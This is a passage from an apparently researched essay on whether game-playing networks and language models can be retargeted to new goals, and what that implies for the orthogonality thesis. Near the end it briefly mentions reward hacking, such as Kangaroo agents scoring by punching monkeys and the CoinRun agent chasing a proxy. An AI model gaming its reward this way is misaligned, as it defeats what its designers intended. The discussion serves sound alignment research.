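The edits gave only partial control. Mini and colleagues measured it by taking the geometric mean of the network's probabilities for each step on the direct path to the chosen square. Averaged over all squares in 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At those averages, the network would follow a ten-step path without a wrong turn only about 1% or 3% of the time, although it could still arrive by a less direct route. Retargeting worked best for squares near the usual path to the top right-hand corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the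 cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

The edits moved the target, but the network still approached it. Setting a high value in a cheese channel has much the same effect as placing cheese at the corresponding spot. Reversing the goal would require making the network avoid the cheese.

Another experiment came closer to testing this. Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network was running made the network much less likely to go towards the cheese. It seemed to act as if the cheese were not there, rather than avoiding it. Adding the vector did not change how often the network went towards the cheese.

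A similar vector for the top right-hand corner had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the network further into the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. So the researchers could strengthen or weaken some existing tendencies, but they did not find a single control that could make the network either seek a target or avoid it.

### Changing plans in Sokoban

In the maze, the network only had to walk to a location. Sokoban requires more planning. The player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small warehouse and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

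In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in rules or search. The network keeps a grid of activations that matches the board and updates it several times before each move. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

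They then tested whether the network followed these plans. They designed levels with both a short and a long solution, and edited the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random edits of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player's route: planned edit | Player's route: random edit | Box's route: planned edit | Box's route: random edit |
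|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | **99%** | 28% | **81%** | 4% |

Success rates varied widely between random edits, so the comparison is most convincing in the third layer.

These levels were simple and specially designed. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried to redirect boxes in difficult ordinary levels, using a similar network. Their edits worked 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% if success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Edits mostly failed when the push would have left a box stuck. When the researchers forced a bad plan and then stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it.

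The edits changed the route, but the network still worked towards solving the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change which target the network would fill next, which is closer to changing its goal. Those edits worked only about 5% of the time on average. The probe for the next target was less accurate than the one for box movements, so the researchers may not have found the right activations to edit.

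**The plan and the values share activations.** *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the network's weights to find out how it builds a plan, and identifies 59 channels that store planned movements. Erasing the information that these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box and player movements changed the network's next move as intended 88% of the time.

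The network builds a plan in these channels in several stages:

1. It marks squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If several routes remain for a box, the one with the strongest activation suppresses the others.

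The weights in the second stage contain part of a world model, because they represent how each move changes position. That knowledge would be useful for any goal that involves pushing boxes. But the activations also work somewhat like a value function, since targets make them positive, obstacles make them negative, and the network uses their strength to choose between routes. Changing the activations to alter the network's preferences would therefore also change its plan.

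One part of the goal, the preference for short solutions, doesn't seem to be stored as a value. The network learned this preference because it lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but its path channels don't record a route's length. It tends to choose a short route because the marks from the box and the target meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the network take the longer of two routes, but a programmer who wanted it to prefer long solutions in general would find no stored penalty to reverse.

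The 2025 paper describes this network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. A year earlier, many of the same researchers had concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They had looked for a separate record of each plan's value and found none. This may be because the values are mixed in with the plans, as the later work found.

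None of the maze or Sokoban experiments gave a network a kind of goal it hadn't been trained on. They moved a familiar target, weakened its influence on the network or changed the route to it. Even moving a target is normal in Sokoban, where the targets are in different places in every level. A test comparable to switching from Hex to Rex would have to make the network keep boxes off the targets.

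### Look-ahead and habits in a chess network

In a two-player game, a plan also has to allow for an opponent. Leela Chess Zero is an AlphaZero-style program and the strongest neural-network chess engine. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied its network without the external search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not.

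Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on a puzzle, replaced its activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move. In a middle layer, the square where the player's *next* move after the current one would land had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations was enough to reduce a 50% probability to about 13%. Among the other squares not directly involved in the current move or the alteration, the largest effect was less than a third as big, measured in log odds. The researchers also trained a probe that identified the player's best next move from Leela's activations with 92% accuracy.

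Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

This look-ahead depends on the goal of chess because it represents the moves good players would make when both want to win. If both wanted to lose, it would often predict the wrong moves, although Blass and Muller's argument suggests it could be right for much of the game.

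Leela also has parts that seem to depend only on the dynamics. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the network's 360 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares, have connections that closely follow how a knight, bishop or rook moves. A knight moves the same way whether a player wants to give checkmate or be checkmated, so these heads could be useful for a new goal. None of these studies tested whether the rest of the network could use them for one.

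**Leela can find a winning move and then not play it.** In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela would play if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at a middle layer would give the correct move but the final output was a different one. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The look-ahead still worked normally, so a failure to calculate the winning line does not explain the wrong final moves.

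Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's last layers increasingly favour safe play. When they changed the activations to counteract this preference, Leela chose the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. The change made use of a calculation the network had already done, which is some of the clearest evidence that a network's calculations and preferences can be partly separate.

But the changed preference concerned style of play, and the network's goal was still to win. Its value function already favoured the correct move in 97% of these puzzles, while its policy chose another. Changing the goal of a network like this might therefore require separate changes to its value function, its policy and the look-ahead that both use.

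## Language models given a new game or a new goal in words

Changing the goal of a chess network such as Leela might require editing several parts of it, while a language model, a network trained to continue text, seems to need only one sentence. A user can type "whoever completes a chain loses", and the model can usually explain what that means. The model then appears to switch goals without extra work, as a person can in Frostbite.

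But understanding a goal and playing well for it are separate abilities. A model might correctly name the winner of any finished game of Rex and still build chains when it plays, because most of what it has read about this kind of board is about Hex.

### Stating a rule and using it

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tests whether models understand a reversed goal. A model receives a finished game of noughts and crosses and the rule that three in a row loses, and has to name the winner. A second test does the same with Reversi (also called Othello) on a 5×5 board, where the player with fewer pieces wins. The model never chooses a move, so the tests don't measure how well it could play for the new goal.

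*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) includes ordinary checkers and a version with new goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.997 on the ordinary game and 0.999 on the new version, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.930 and 0.943. These scores are not win rates, so they don't measure how well the models played under the new goals.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether GPT-4 understood a changed rule of chess and whether it could apply it. They told the model that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, then asked whether each of 400 short openings was legal. Half were, so guessing would score 50%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 87.8% in ordinary chess to 53.6% with the swapped pieces, even though it correctly answered every question about where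 the knights and bishops now started.

That test changed the starting layout and covered only legality. Another of their tests, using the card game SET, came closer to a change of goal because it kept the same cards and changed only the definition of a successful set. Each card has a colour, shape, shading and number. Players normally look for three cards that are either all the same or all different in each of these respects. In the altered version, exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number.

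GPT-4 was given two cards of a set and had to find the third. It always succeeded under the usual rule, but under an altered rule it succeeded 61% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 21% without. It passed 96% of the checks on whether it understood the altered rule with step-by-step reasoning, and 74% without. Under the altered rule, two cards in the full deck would complete a set instead of one, so the drop was not caused by there being fewer right answers.

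In a test of two-digit addition in base 9, GPT-4 scored 38.6% from instructions alone and 88.4% after seeing 16 worked examples. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these scores are out of date, but few later tests separate learning from instructions and learning from examples as clearly.

### A chess network on unfamiliar boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied a network of the type used in language models, but trained only on chess. It reads a position as a line of text and outputs a move without search. It learned by copying Stockfish's choices in about 525 million positions. The researchers excluded every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

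On puzzles containing such positions, the network chose Stockfish's move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on familiar puzzles. The researchers then filled boards with up to 15 white knights. The network still made legal moves in 90.2% of them, but it matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2%. Its knowledge of how pieces move carried over to these unusual boards better than its ability to choose good moves.

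In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but the goal stays the same. The network's rating on Lichess was 1571 at Chess960 and 1550 at ordinary chess, a difference well within the margin of error. But in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for its moves as before.

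They also tested the network on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still has to give checkmate, while Black wins by capturing every pawn. Black therefore has a new goal, but also faces an unfamiliar army. The network came last in this tournament, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 45 in 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table of results implies 45, and 76 is the total for both colours.)

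The network's input had no place for a goal, so it could not be given Black's new one. It could still win some games because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, so many moves serve both goals. Mészáros and colleagues point out that the network did better with Black's new goal than with White's familiar one. That may only mean that Black is easier to play, since Black won 61% of the games between the five engines.

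### Practice at one game, tests on another

A language model might also learn general habits from one game that help in others. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models through self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. They then tested the models on three new games: Snake, a dice game and a bluffing game. The table shows average win rates against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

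| Player | Three training games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before self-play | 18% | 19% |
| Model with ordinary instruction training | 49% | 66% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses only | 37% | 69% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker only | 36% | 69% |
| Trained on negotiation only | 28% | 69% |
| Trained on all three games | 47% | **72%** |

Most of the rise from 19% to 72% seems to come from learning to follow instructions and work through a problem, with little from knowledge of any particular game. The base model did worse than random play at noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, so it probably had trouble producing valid moves. A model with ordinary instruction training, and no self-play on these games, reached 66%. Which game a model had practised also made little difference.

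Testing against a fixed opponent also obscured differences between the players. All three single-game specialists won about 98% of their dice games against Gemini, but when they played each other, the poker specialist won 91.7% and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

Self-play on all three games also raised one base model's average on eight mathematics and reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model already trained heavily on reasoning improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. This fits the same explanation, because a model that already has good general habits would gain less from games.

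In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built an agent called CEL around a small language model. CEL starts without the rules and is told only whether it has won or lost. After every five games, it rewrites two plain-English documents, one describing the rules and the other giving advice on strategy. Training also adjusts the model's parameters to make wins more likely.

The researchers trained CEL on Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. They then froze its parameters and gave it Minesweeper, for which it had to write a new rulebook.

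| Player | Success at Minesweeper |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, given the correct rules | 25.8% |
| CEL trained on Frozen Lake | 46.9% |
| CEL trained on Minesweeper | 53.5% |

By the formula used earlier, the retained share is (46.9 − 25.8)/(53.5 − 25.8), or about 76%. That is probably too high, because the untrained model did not write and revise a rulebook over many games. Some of the gain may therefore come from the rulebook rather than from anything CEL learned on Frozen Lake. The comparison lacks a control in which an untrained model keeps its own rulebook.

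The result still shows that knowing the rules isn't enough to play well, since the untrained model had the correct rules. CEL's rulebook also states the goal of the game under a separate heading, where a person could read and edit it. One version of that entry wrongly required a winning Minesweeper board to have no hidden squares, although the mines stay hidden. Wang and colleagues did not try replacing the entry with a different goal.

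### Letting the model write the game and a search play it

A language model doesn't have to choose the moves. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games between random players. The model then turned the rules into a Python program, called a *code world model*. The process has four steps:

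1. The language model writes functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, detect the end of the game and return the payoffs.
2. Automatic tests compare the program's results with the recorded games.
3. The language model receives the error messages and corrects the code, until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.
4. Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished program to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations for each one.

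Writing the game as code separates its dynamics from its goal, which a trained network mixes together. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the function `apply_action` carries out moves and `get_rewards` returns the payoffs. To turn Hex into Rex, a programmer or the language model would only have to reverse the signs in `get_rewards`. The search would then look for good Rex moves from scratch, as UCT does when someone edits a GDL description. The language model has to express the new goal correctly in code, but it doesn't have to work out how to play for it.

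Lehrach and colleagues sometimes also had the language model write several value functions, then chose the best through a tournament. After a switch from Hex to Rex, the model would have to write new value functions.

The researchers compared this method with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The search did better in all five games in which players can see everything, including two invented for the study. It was also about as strong as the same search using the game's real code. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games overall, and did worse only in Hand of War, another game invented for the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, and a stronger model choosing moves directly might narrow the gap.

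The method depends on correct code. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the program still failed more than a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to the language model. It did no worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at this game only because Gemini played very badly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that even a program that predicts random games accurately can be inadequate for playing well, for example because it gets a rare rule wrong. A change of goal could expose such errors, because good play for the new goal may lead to positions that the recorded games rarely reached.

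### Working out an unfamiliar game under time pressure

*The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025) presents a contest in which programs must adapt to altered versions of Othello. A program has about 60 seconds to investigate a new version by trying moves in a simulator, then about 10 seconds of thinking time for the whole game. Some versions change the board's size or block certain squares. Others change how captures work or who moves next. Reverse Othello changes only the goal, so that the player with fewer pieces wins.

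Kim's sample program shows how easily a reversal can go wrong. When it detects the reversed goal, it changes the sign of its value for every square. This makes some sense for corners, because nobody can recapture a piece there, so it helps its owner in ordinary Othello and hurts them in the reversed game. But the program also penalises mobility, which the evidence from give-away checkers suggests is useful under both goals, and it keeps its bonus for capturing pieces, which now works against it. The pilot tournament that Kim describes used a board with blocked squares, so it doesn't show how well any program handled the reversal.

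Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, tested language models that can read images on 100 short games adapted from popular phone and computer games. For comparison, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes each. The models had the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second while they decided what to do. The best model averaged 8.5 on a scale where the median human score in each game was 100. The leading models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no significant difference between them. Newer models have since replaced all three.

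The researchers averaged the scores with a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply, and raised any score below 1 to 1. The models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games. If a third of the games score 1, an average of about 25 in the rest gives an overall 8.5. So the models failed almost completely at some games and played many others at a fraction of the human level. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world works.

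The models received a description of each game, so they did not have to discover the goal entirely by themselves. The whole game was new, not just the goal, so a low score could come from trouble with the controls, the dynamics or the goal.

### The same game with the opposite goal

The table sorts these tests by what they change.

| Test | What changes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped knights and bishops (Wu and colleagues) | Layout | Judging whether moves are legal |
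| Altered SET (Wu and colleagues) | Goal | Finding one card |
| Reversed noughts and crosses and Reversi (*Beyond Perception Errors*) | Goal | Naming the winner |
| Chess960 (Mészáros and colleagues) | Layout | Play |
| Horde as Black (Mészáros and colleagues) | Goal and the opponent's army | Play, without being told the goal |
| New games (Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Ying and colleagues) | Dynamics and goal together | Play |

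None of these studies measures how well a language model plays a familiar game when it is told to pursue the opposite goal and the game's dynamics stay the same. That experiment is the most needed to show whether a model can be retargeted with a sentence.

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), language models played normal Nim from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 against a tree search with 1,000 simulations per move. The stronger models won nearly every game, even when they moved first and the search could have forced a win. They were less reliable at noughts and crosses, probably because Nim has a simple winning rule, the nim-sum, that a model can recall and apply.

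In misère Nim, the normal strategy goes wrong only when exactly one large heap is left, which is the case in 96 of the 384 positions counted earlier. A model that kept using the normal strategy despite the new goal would choose the wrong move in all 96, but would make no mistakes in the 272 positions with more than one large heap. An average over all positions would hide this difference, so the experimenter should report the two groups separately.

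Misère Nim also has a well-known strategy, so a model could pass by recalling that instead. Rex on a small board would be a harder test, because a solver can check every move but there is much less written advice for the model to recall. The experimenter could first ask the model to name the winner of finished boards, then have it choose moves in both Hex and Rex, and finally have it write the rules as code that a search program uses to play. If the model named the winners correctly and the search played well with its code, but the model's own moves were much worse in Rex than in Hex, it would have understood the new goal without being able to transfer its Hex skill to Rex.

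## What the evidence from games shows about the orthogonality thesis

If a language model could play Rex as well as it plays Hex after reading one sentence about the new goal, it would be a small working example of the orthogonality thesis. The players that researchers have tested fall short of this. A plain search can pursue any goal immediately but plays weakly, while most trained networks play well for one goal and need more training for another. Whether these results count against the thesis depends on which version of it is being tested, since writers have used the name for at least four different claims.

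### Four claims with one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. In his version, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong calls this version false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't act on it. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations. He thinks his arguments support, but don't prove, the claim for agents that people could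 build.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky adds a stronger version, in which pursuing a goal involves *no extra difficulty* beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. He imagines that if aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a lot of them. According to the strong version, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them, without being twisted or inefficient. Impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, don't count against the claim, because nobody could achieve them however high the pay.

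A third claim is that a single finished system can have a *swappable goal*, meaning that it can take up a different goal while it is running. Beren, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, calls this orthogonality at runtime and contrasts it with orthogonality in design, where builders can make a system for any goal but each system may be unable to change its goal.

The last claim, *equal ease of training*, is that a training method produces equally capable systems for all goals with the same effort. Hardly anyone defends it in this form, but some of the evidence people cite about orthogonality is really about training.

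If one strong player can switch between many goals, strong players with those goals are possible. But such players can exist even if none of them can switch. For example, the Hex network lost every game of Rex, yet Soemers and colleagues had trained another network that played Rex well. And some possible agent might still have a goal that no known training method can produce.

| Version | What games can test | What games leave open |
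|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Whether strong players exist for many goals in the same game | Whether the same is true of agents with general intelligence |
| No extra difficulty | Whether finding good moves is harder than the goal requires | Whether wanting something for its own sake adds any difficulty |
| Swappable goal | The whole claim, for one system at a time | Whether other designs would do better |
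| Equal ease of training | The whole claim, for one training method at a time | Whether better methods would remove the differences |

Games can test only part of the claim about extra difficulty. Yudkowsky says the claim would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, since that blind spot would limit its intelligence. A Hex program doesn't evaluate whether Hex is worth winning, so it can't reveal this kind of problem.

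### An argument from games

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* comes closest to a published argument from games. Dung writes that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can make a system excellent at maximizing almost any reward function, even one as simple as a video game score. If the reward determines the system's final goal, then its skill is independent of that goal. Dung treats this as some reason to believe the thesis, not as proof. He leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems.

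An argument of this kind needs four premises:

1. A procedure for finding moves can take the goal as an input.
2. The procedure works about as well for one goal as for another.
3. Systems that learn have this form, or their builders can give it to them.
4. The payoff in a game is like a final goal in the ways that matter.

If all four are true, skill doesn't depend on the final goal even in systems that learn, and we have reason to expect the same outside games.

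### Can a procedure take the goal as an input?

A search without learned knowledge can clearly be given a new goal without changing how it searches. UCT needs only a different `goal` rule in a GDL description, and a search that uses a code world model needs only a different `get_rewards` function. Armstrong makes the same point about an ideal rational agent, which gives every outcome a number, its *utility*, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Replacing the utilities changes the agent's goal but not how it reasons, so he considers the orthogonality thesis trivially true for such agents. Neural networks and people are not built this way, so he looks for other arguments to cover them.

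Every design also limits which goals it can accept. GDL attaches payoffs to positions, so a goal can depend on earlier events in the game only if the position records them. An XLand goal has to combine statements from a set of about 200. Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, the theoretical agent AIXI-tl, which can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Redesigning it to pursue the goal of making huge diamonds would be hard.

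Yudkowsky doesn't see this as an objection, because the orthogonality thesis requires only that for each goal, some possible agent has it, not that one design suits every goal. That answer defends the thesis as a claim about which agents are possible, but a claim that a system's goal can be swapped has to specify which goals the system can accept.

### Does the procedure work equally well for every goal?

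How well a player does in absolute terms depends on the goal. The game-playing program Fluxplayer did well when the goal described something that builds up gradually and poorly when it didn't. Richard Guy could solve Dawson's Chess with one goal, but with the goal reversed, the game stayed unsolved for more than 70 years.

A defender of the strong version can fairly reply that some goals are harder than others, and that the claim already allows for this. But the reply needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how well existing programs do. Otherwise a defender could blame every failure on the goal, and no evidence could count against the claim. Yudkowsky himself rules out that defence, because he intends the claim to be true in practice, not just by definition.

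Solved games provide one such measure. In an invented example, a search finds a winning move in 90% of the Hex positions where one exists and 84% of the Rex positions where one exists. A random move would win in 50% of those Hex positions and 20% of those Rex positions. The search therefore covers (90 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 80% of the distance from random to perfect play in Hex, and (84 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 80% in Rex. The lower score in Rex would reflect only how rare winning moves are. A fuller test would also have to measure how hard those moves are to recognize.

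People also disagree about what it means to do well. Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, proposes in *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* to measure an agent's intelligence by how much it tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which are things that help with almost any final goal, such as collecting energy. She wants to avoid judging agents by goals they don't have, for example by calling a paperclip maker stupid because it makes few staples.

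Some goals make an agent less intelligent by Taylor's standard. Her example is the goal of dying as fast as possible, which Lake and colleagues also included in their list of goals for Frostbite. A player that lost all its lives at the first opportunity would achieve this goal perfectly but be very unintelligent by Taylor's standard.

Judging each player by its own goal seems a better way to test whether skill can serve any goal. Under Taylor's measure, part of the connection between goals and intelligence follows from the definition. She is more interested in goals that make an agent especially intelligent. In games, a preference for positions with many legal moves might do this, because mobility helps under many different payoffs.

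### Do systems that learn have this form?

The experiments count most clearly against this premise, because a network trained for one goal usually needs more training before it can play well for another.

Beren describes a fully separated system, in which a world model predicts what each action leads to, a reward function ranks the results, and a planner looks for the best plan. Builders can replace any one part without changing the others, but planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. They therefore usually train a network to produce moves or values directly, which takes much less computation as long as the goal stays the same. Some networks also learn only the facts that matter for their own reward, and nobody can recover other facts from them later. Beren concludes that real systems trade flexibility for efficiency to different degrees.

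The results from games fit this account. Adding a trained policy network made Hex search far stronger, but only the search without the network could be switched completely to a different goal.

The drawbacks of flexibility vary, however. Learning to forecast more than the winner made KataGo stronger, whereas the XLand agent, despite its range of goals, still improved a lot with a little specialized training. The number of goals needed also matters. If each goal's specialist takes 20 hours to train and one flexible player takes 100, specialists take less total time for up to four goals, and the flexible player takes less for six or more. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the flexible player is good enough at each goal.

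Practice seems to matter more than how opposed two goals are. In self-play, a single AlphaZero-type network chooses moves for both sides, whose payoffs are exact opposites. Black wants a black chain at Hex, and so does White at Rex, because a white chain would lose White the game. A Hex network has therefore often played for the outcome that White wants at Rex, but it has only practised doing so with black stones.

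Builders can also design a learning system to switch goals, as the premise requires, either by keeping the rules and payoffs in code and using a search, as Lehrach and colleagues did, or by training one network on many goals. The premise is therefore true if it means that some strong learning systems can switch between some goals, but false if it means that strong learning systems can generally switch to any goal.

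**Defenders reply that the thesis is about what is possible, not what is efficient.** In the comments on *Orthogonality is expensive*, one reader pointed out that the thesis is that intelligence and goals don't have to be tied together, although they may be in a particular system. Another reader considered orthogonality in design to be the core of the thesis, and Beren agreed to clarify that he was discussing only orthogonality at runtime.

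This defence works for the possibility version of the thesis, because a network's failure at Rex doesn't show that no good Rex player can exist. But showing that a goal is possible doesn't show how likely it is in the systems people actually build, or how much effort it would take to build a system with that goal. Armstrong accepts this limit. He writes that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

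In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor argues mainly against the strong version of the orthogonality thesis. She distinguishes two kinds of component that an agent might have. An *orthogonal* component, like a fixed goal, stays the same as the agent becomes more intelligent. A *diagonal* component, like a correct belief, ends up the same in every sufficiently intelligent agent. She argues that real agents don't divide neatly into these two kinds because they also have *oblique* components, which change as intelligence grows but don't end up the same in every agent.

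An AlphaZero-type system contains something like orthogonal, diagonal and oblique parts. The scoring rule is orthogonal because it never changes during training. Facts about which stones are connected are diagonal because every good player of Hex or Rex has to get them right. The value function is oblique because it changes as the network learns but ends up different for the two games. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can answer that the value function is only a forecast and that the final goal is in the scoring rule. That answer works for AlphaZero, but it is less convincing for people or for a system such as MuZero, which has no separate scoring rule. Taylor suggests that what look like values in the human brain may resemble the estimates of a deep Q-network, which combine built-in preferences with what the network has learned about the world.

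She also restates the strong version in terms of program length:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + constant

The formula's sum overestimates the length of the whole program if a goal can reuse parts that the agent already has. The Hex results show a similar effect in training, where a network could probably reuse what it had learned about connections when learning Rex. This counts against the idea that all goals fit a given system equally well, but it doesn't rule out any goal.

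### Some rewards train better players than others

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* asks whether a developer could realistically train a general intelligence with a specific goal, rather than whether such an agent could exist. For narrow goals, the essay's answer so far is no. Chess engines model nothing beyond their 64 squares, and protein-folding models only fold proteins. The essay treats each such case as evidence, usually weak, that a narrow goal gives a system too little to learn from.

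However, these examples combine a narrow goal with a narrow environment. A chess engine never receives information about anything outside the board, so it could not learn about the rest of the world whatever the reward. A fair test would keep the environment complex and change only the reward. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes an essay suggesting that even a simple goal may require many different skills in a complex environment, so a single reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence.

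The hide-and-seek experiment offers some support for that prediction, because agents with a simple goal learned skills that helped a little with other tasks. But its simulated environment is far less varied than the real world. XLand's agents became much more general, but they trained in varied worlds with varied goals, so their success doesn't show how general agents trained on one narrow reward could become.

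Taylor has since given an example from Minecraft, a game in which players explore a large world and gather materials. She writes that rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and finding resources makes it much more likely to win, although the reward no longer matches the goal of winning. She concludes that reinforcement learning is not an orthogonal method, because some rewards produce more capable agents than others. She accepts that some other design might be orthogonal.

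Breakout is a similar case, with the same dynamics under both goals. Rusu and colleagues' networks trained on ordinary Breakout sometimes did better at Timed Breakout than those trained on the timed version. Luck may have played a part, but the result suggests that the most direct reward for a goal isn't always the best one to train with.

Dung acknowledges that training can fail if rewards are too rare. Adding potential-based shaping rewards can sometimes solve this problem without changing the goal. A plain exploration bonus isn't potential-based, so an agent trained with one might keep exploring when it should be trying to win.

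With current training methods, then, an ability is not equally easy to train for every goal. This matters less for the possibility version of the thesis. Dung writes that a critic of the thesis would have to show that having or learning some ability requires a particular final goal. The Minecraft and Breakout examples show only that some rewards make an ability easier to learn.

### Is a payoff like a final goal?

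Even if players could switch freely between payoffs, the argument would still need a link between payoffs and final goals. The fact that a programmer chooses the player's payoff isn't a serious problem on its own. Dung compares an AI system's final goals to basic human drives, such as the need for food and oxygen, which people don't choose either.

The payoff in a game may not be the player's own goal. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A strong Hex program passes because it wins from many positions. But by the same test, the CoinRun agent would have seemed to have the coin as its goal during training, and its later behaviour showed otherwise.

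Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine the two usual ways of finding an agent's goals, watching its behaviour and looking for goals in its internal states. They conclude that neither can measure goal-directedness objectively. Taylor gives a reason to distrust behaviour in particular, which is that a change in an agent's beliefs can cancel out a change in its values. For example, one player thinks half of all opponents are careless. Another thinks two thirds are, but cares only half as much about results against careless opponents. The two players would always choose the same moves.

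Dung avoids the problem by using a less demanding idea of a goal, where saying that a system has a goal just describes a pattern in its behaviour. Game programs can have goals in this sense. The argument's conclusion must then use the same sense, so it can't assume that a future system would be attached to its goal as a person might be.

**Games also have unusually clear goals.** A commenter on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggests that AlphaZero succeeded partly because it is easy to build games in which a program can't get the reward by cheating. In Hex, for example, a program gets the reward for winning only if it has really won. Outside board games, a system can often score well without doing what its designers wanted, as the Kangaroo networks did by punching monkeys. Dung counts such cases in favour of the thesis, since they show skilled pursuit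 of a pointless target. They also show that it can be hard to give a system the intended goal.

A Hex player's goal keeps its meaning however much the player learns, because the rules fix what counts as a chain, and the goals of other board games are fixed in the same way. Taylor argues that real-world goals are different, because agents change their ideas about what exists as they learn, and an old goal may not fit the new ideas. For example, a goal about paperclips depends on a concept that might look arbitrary to an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

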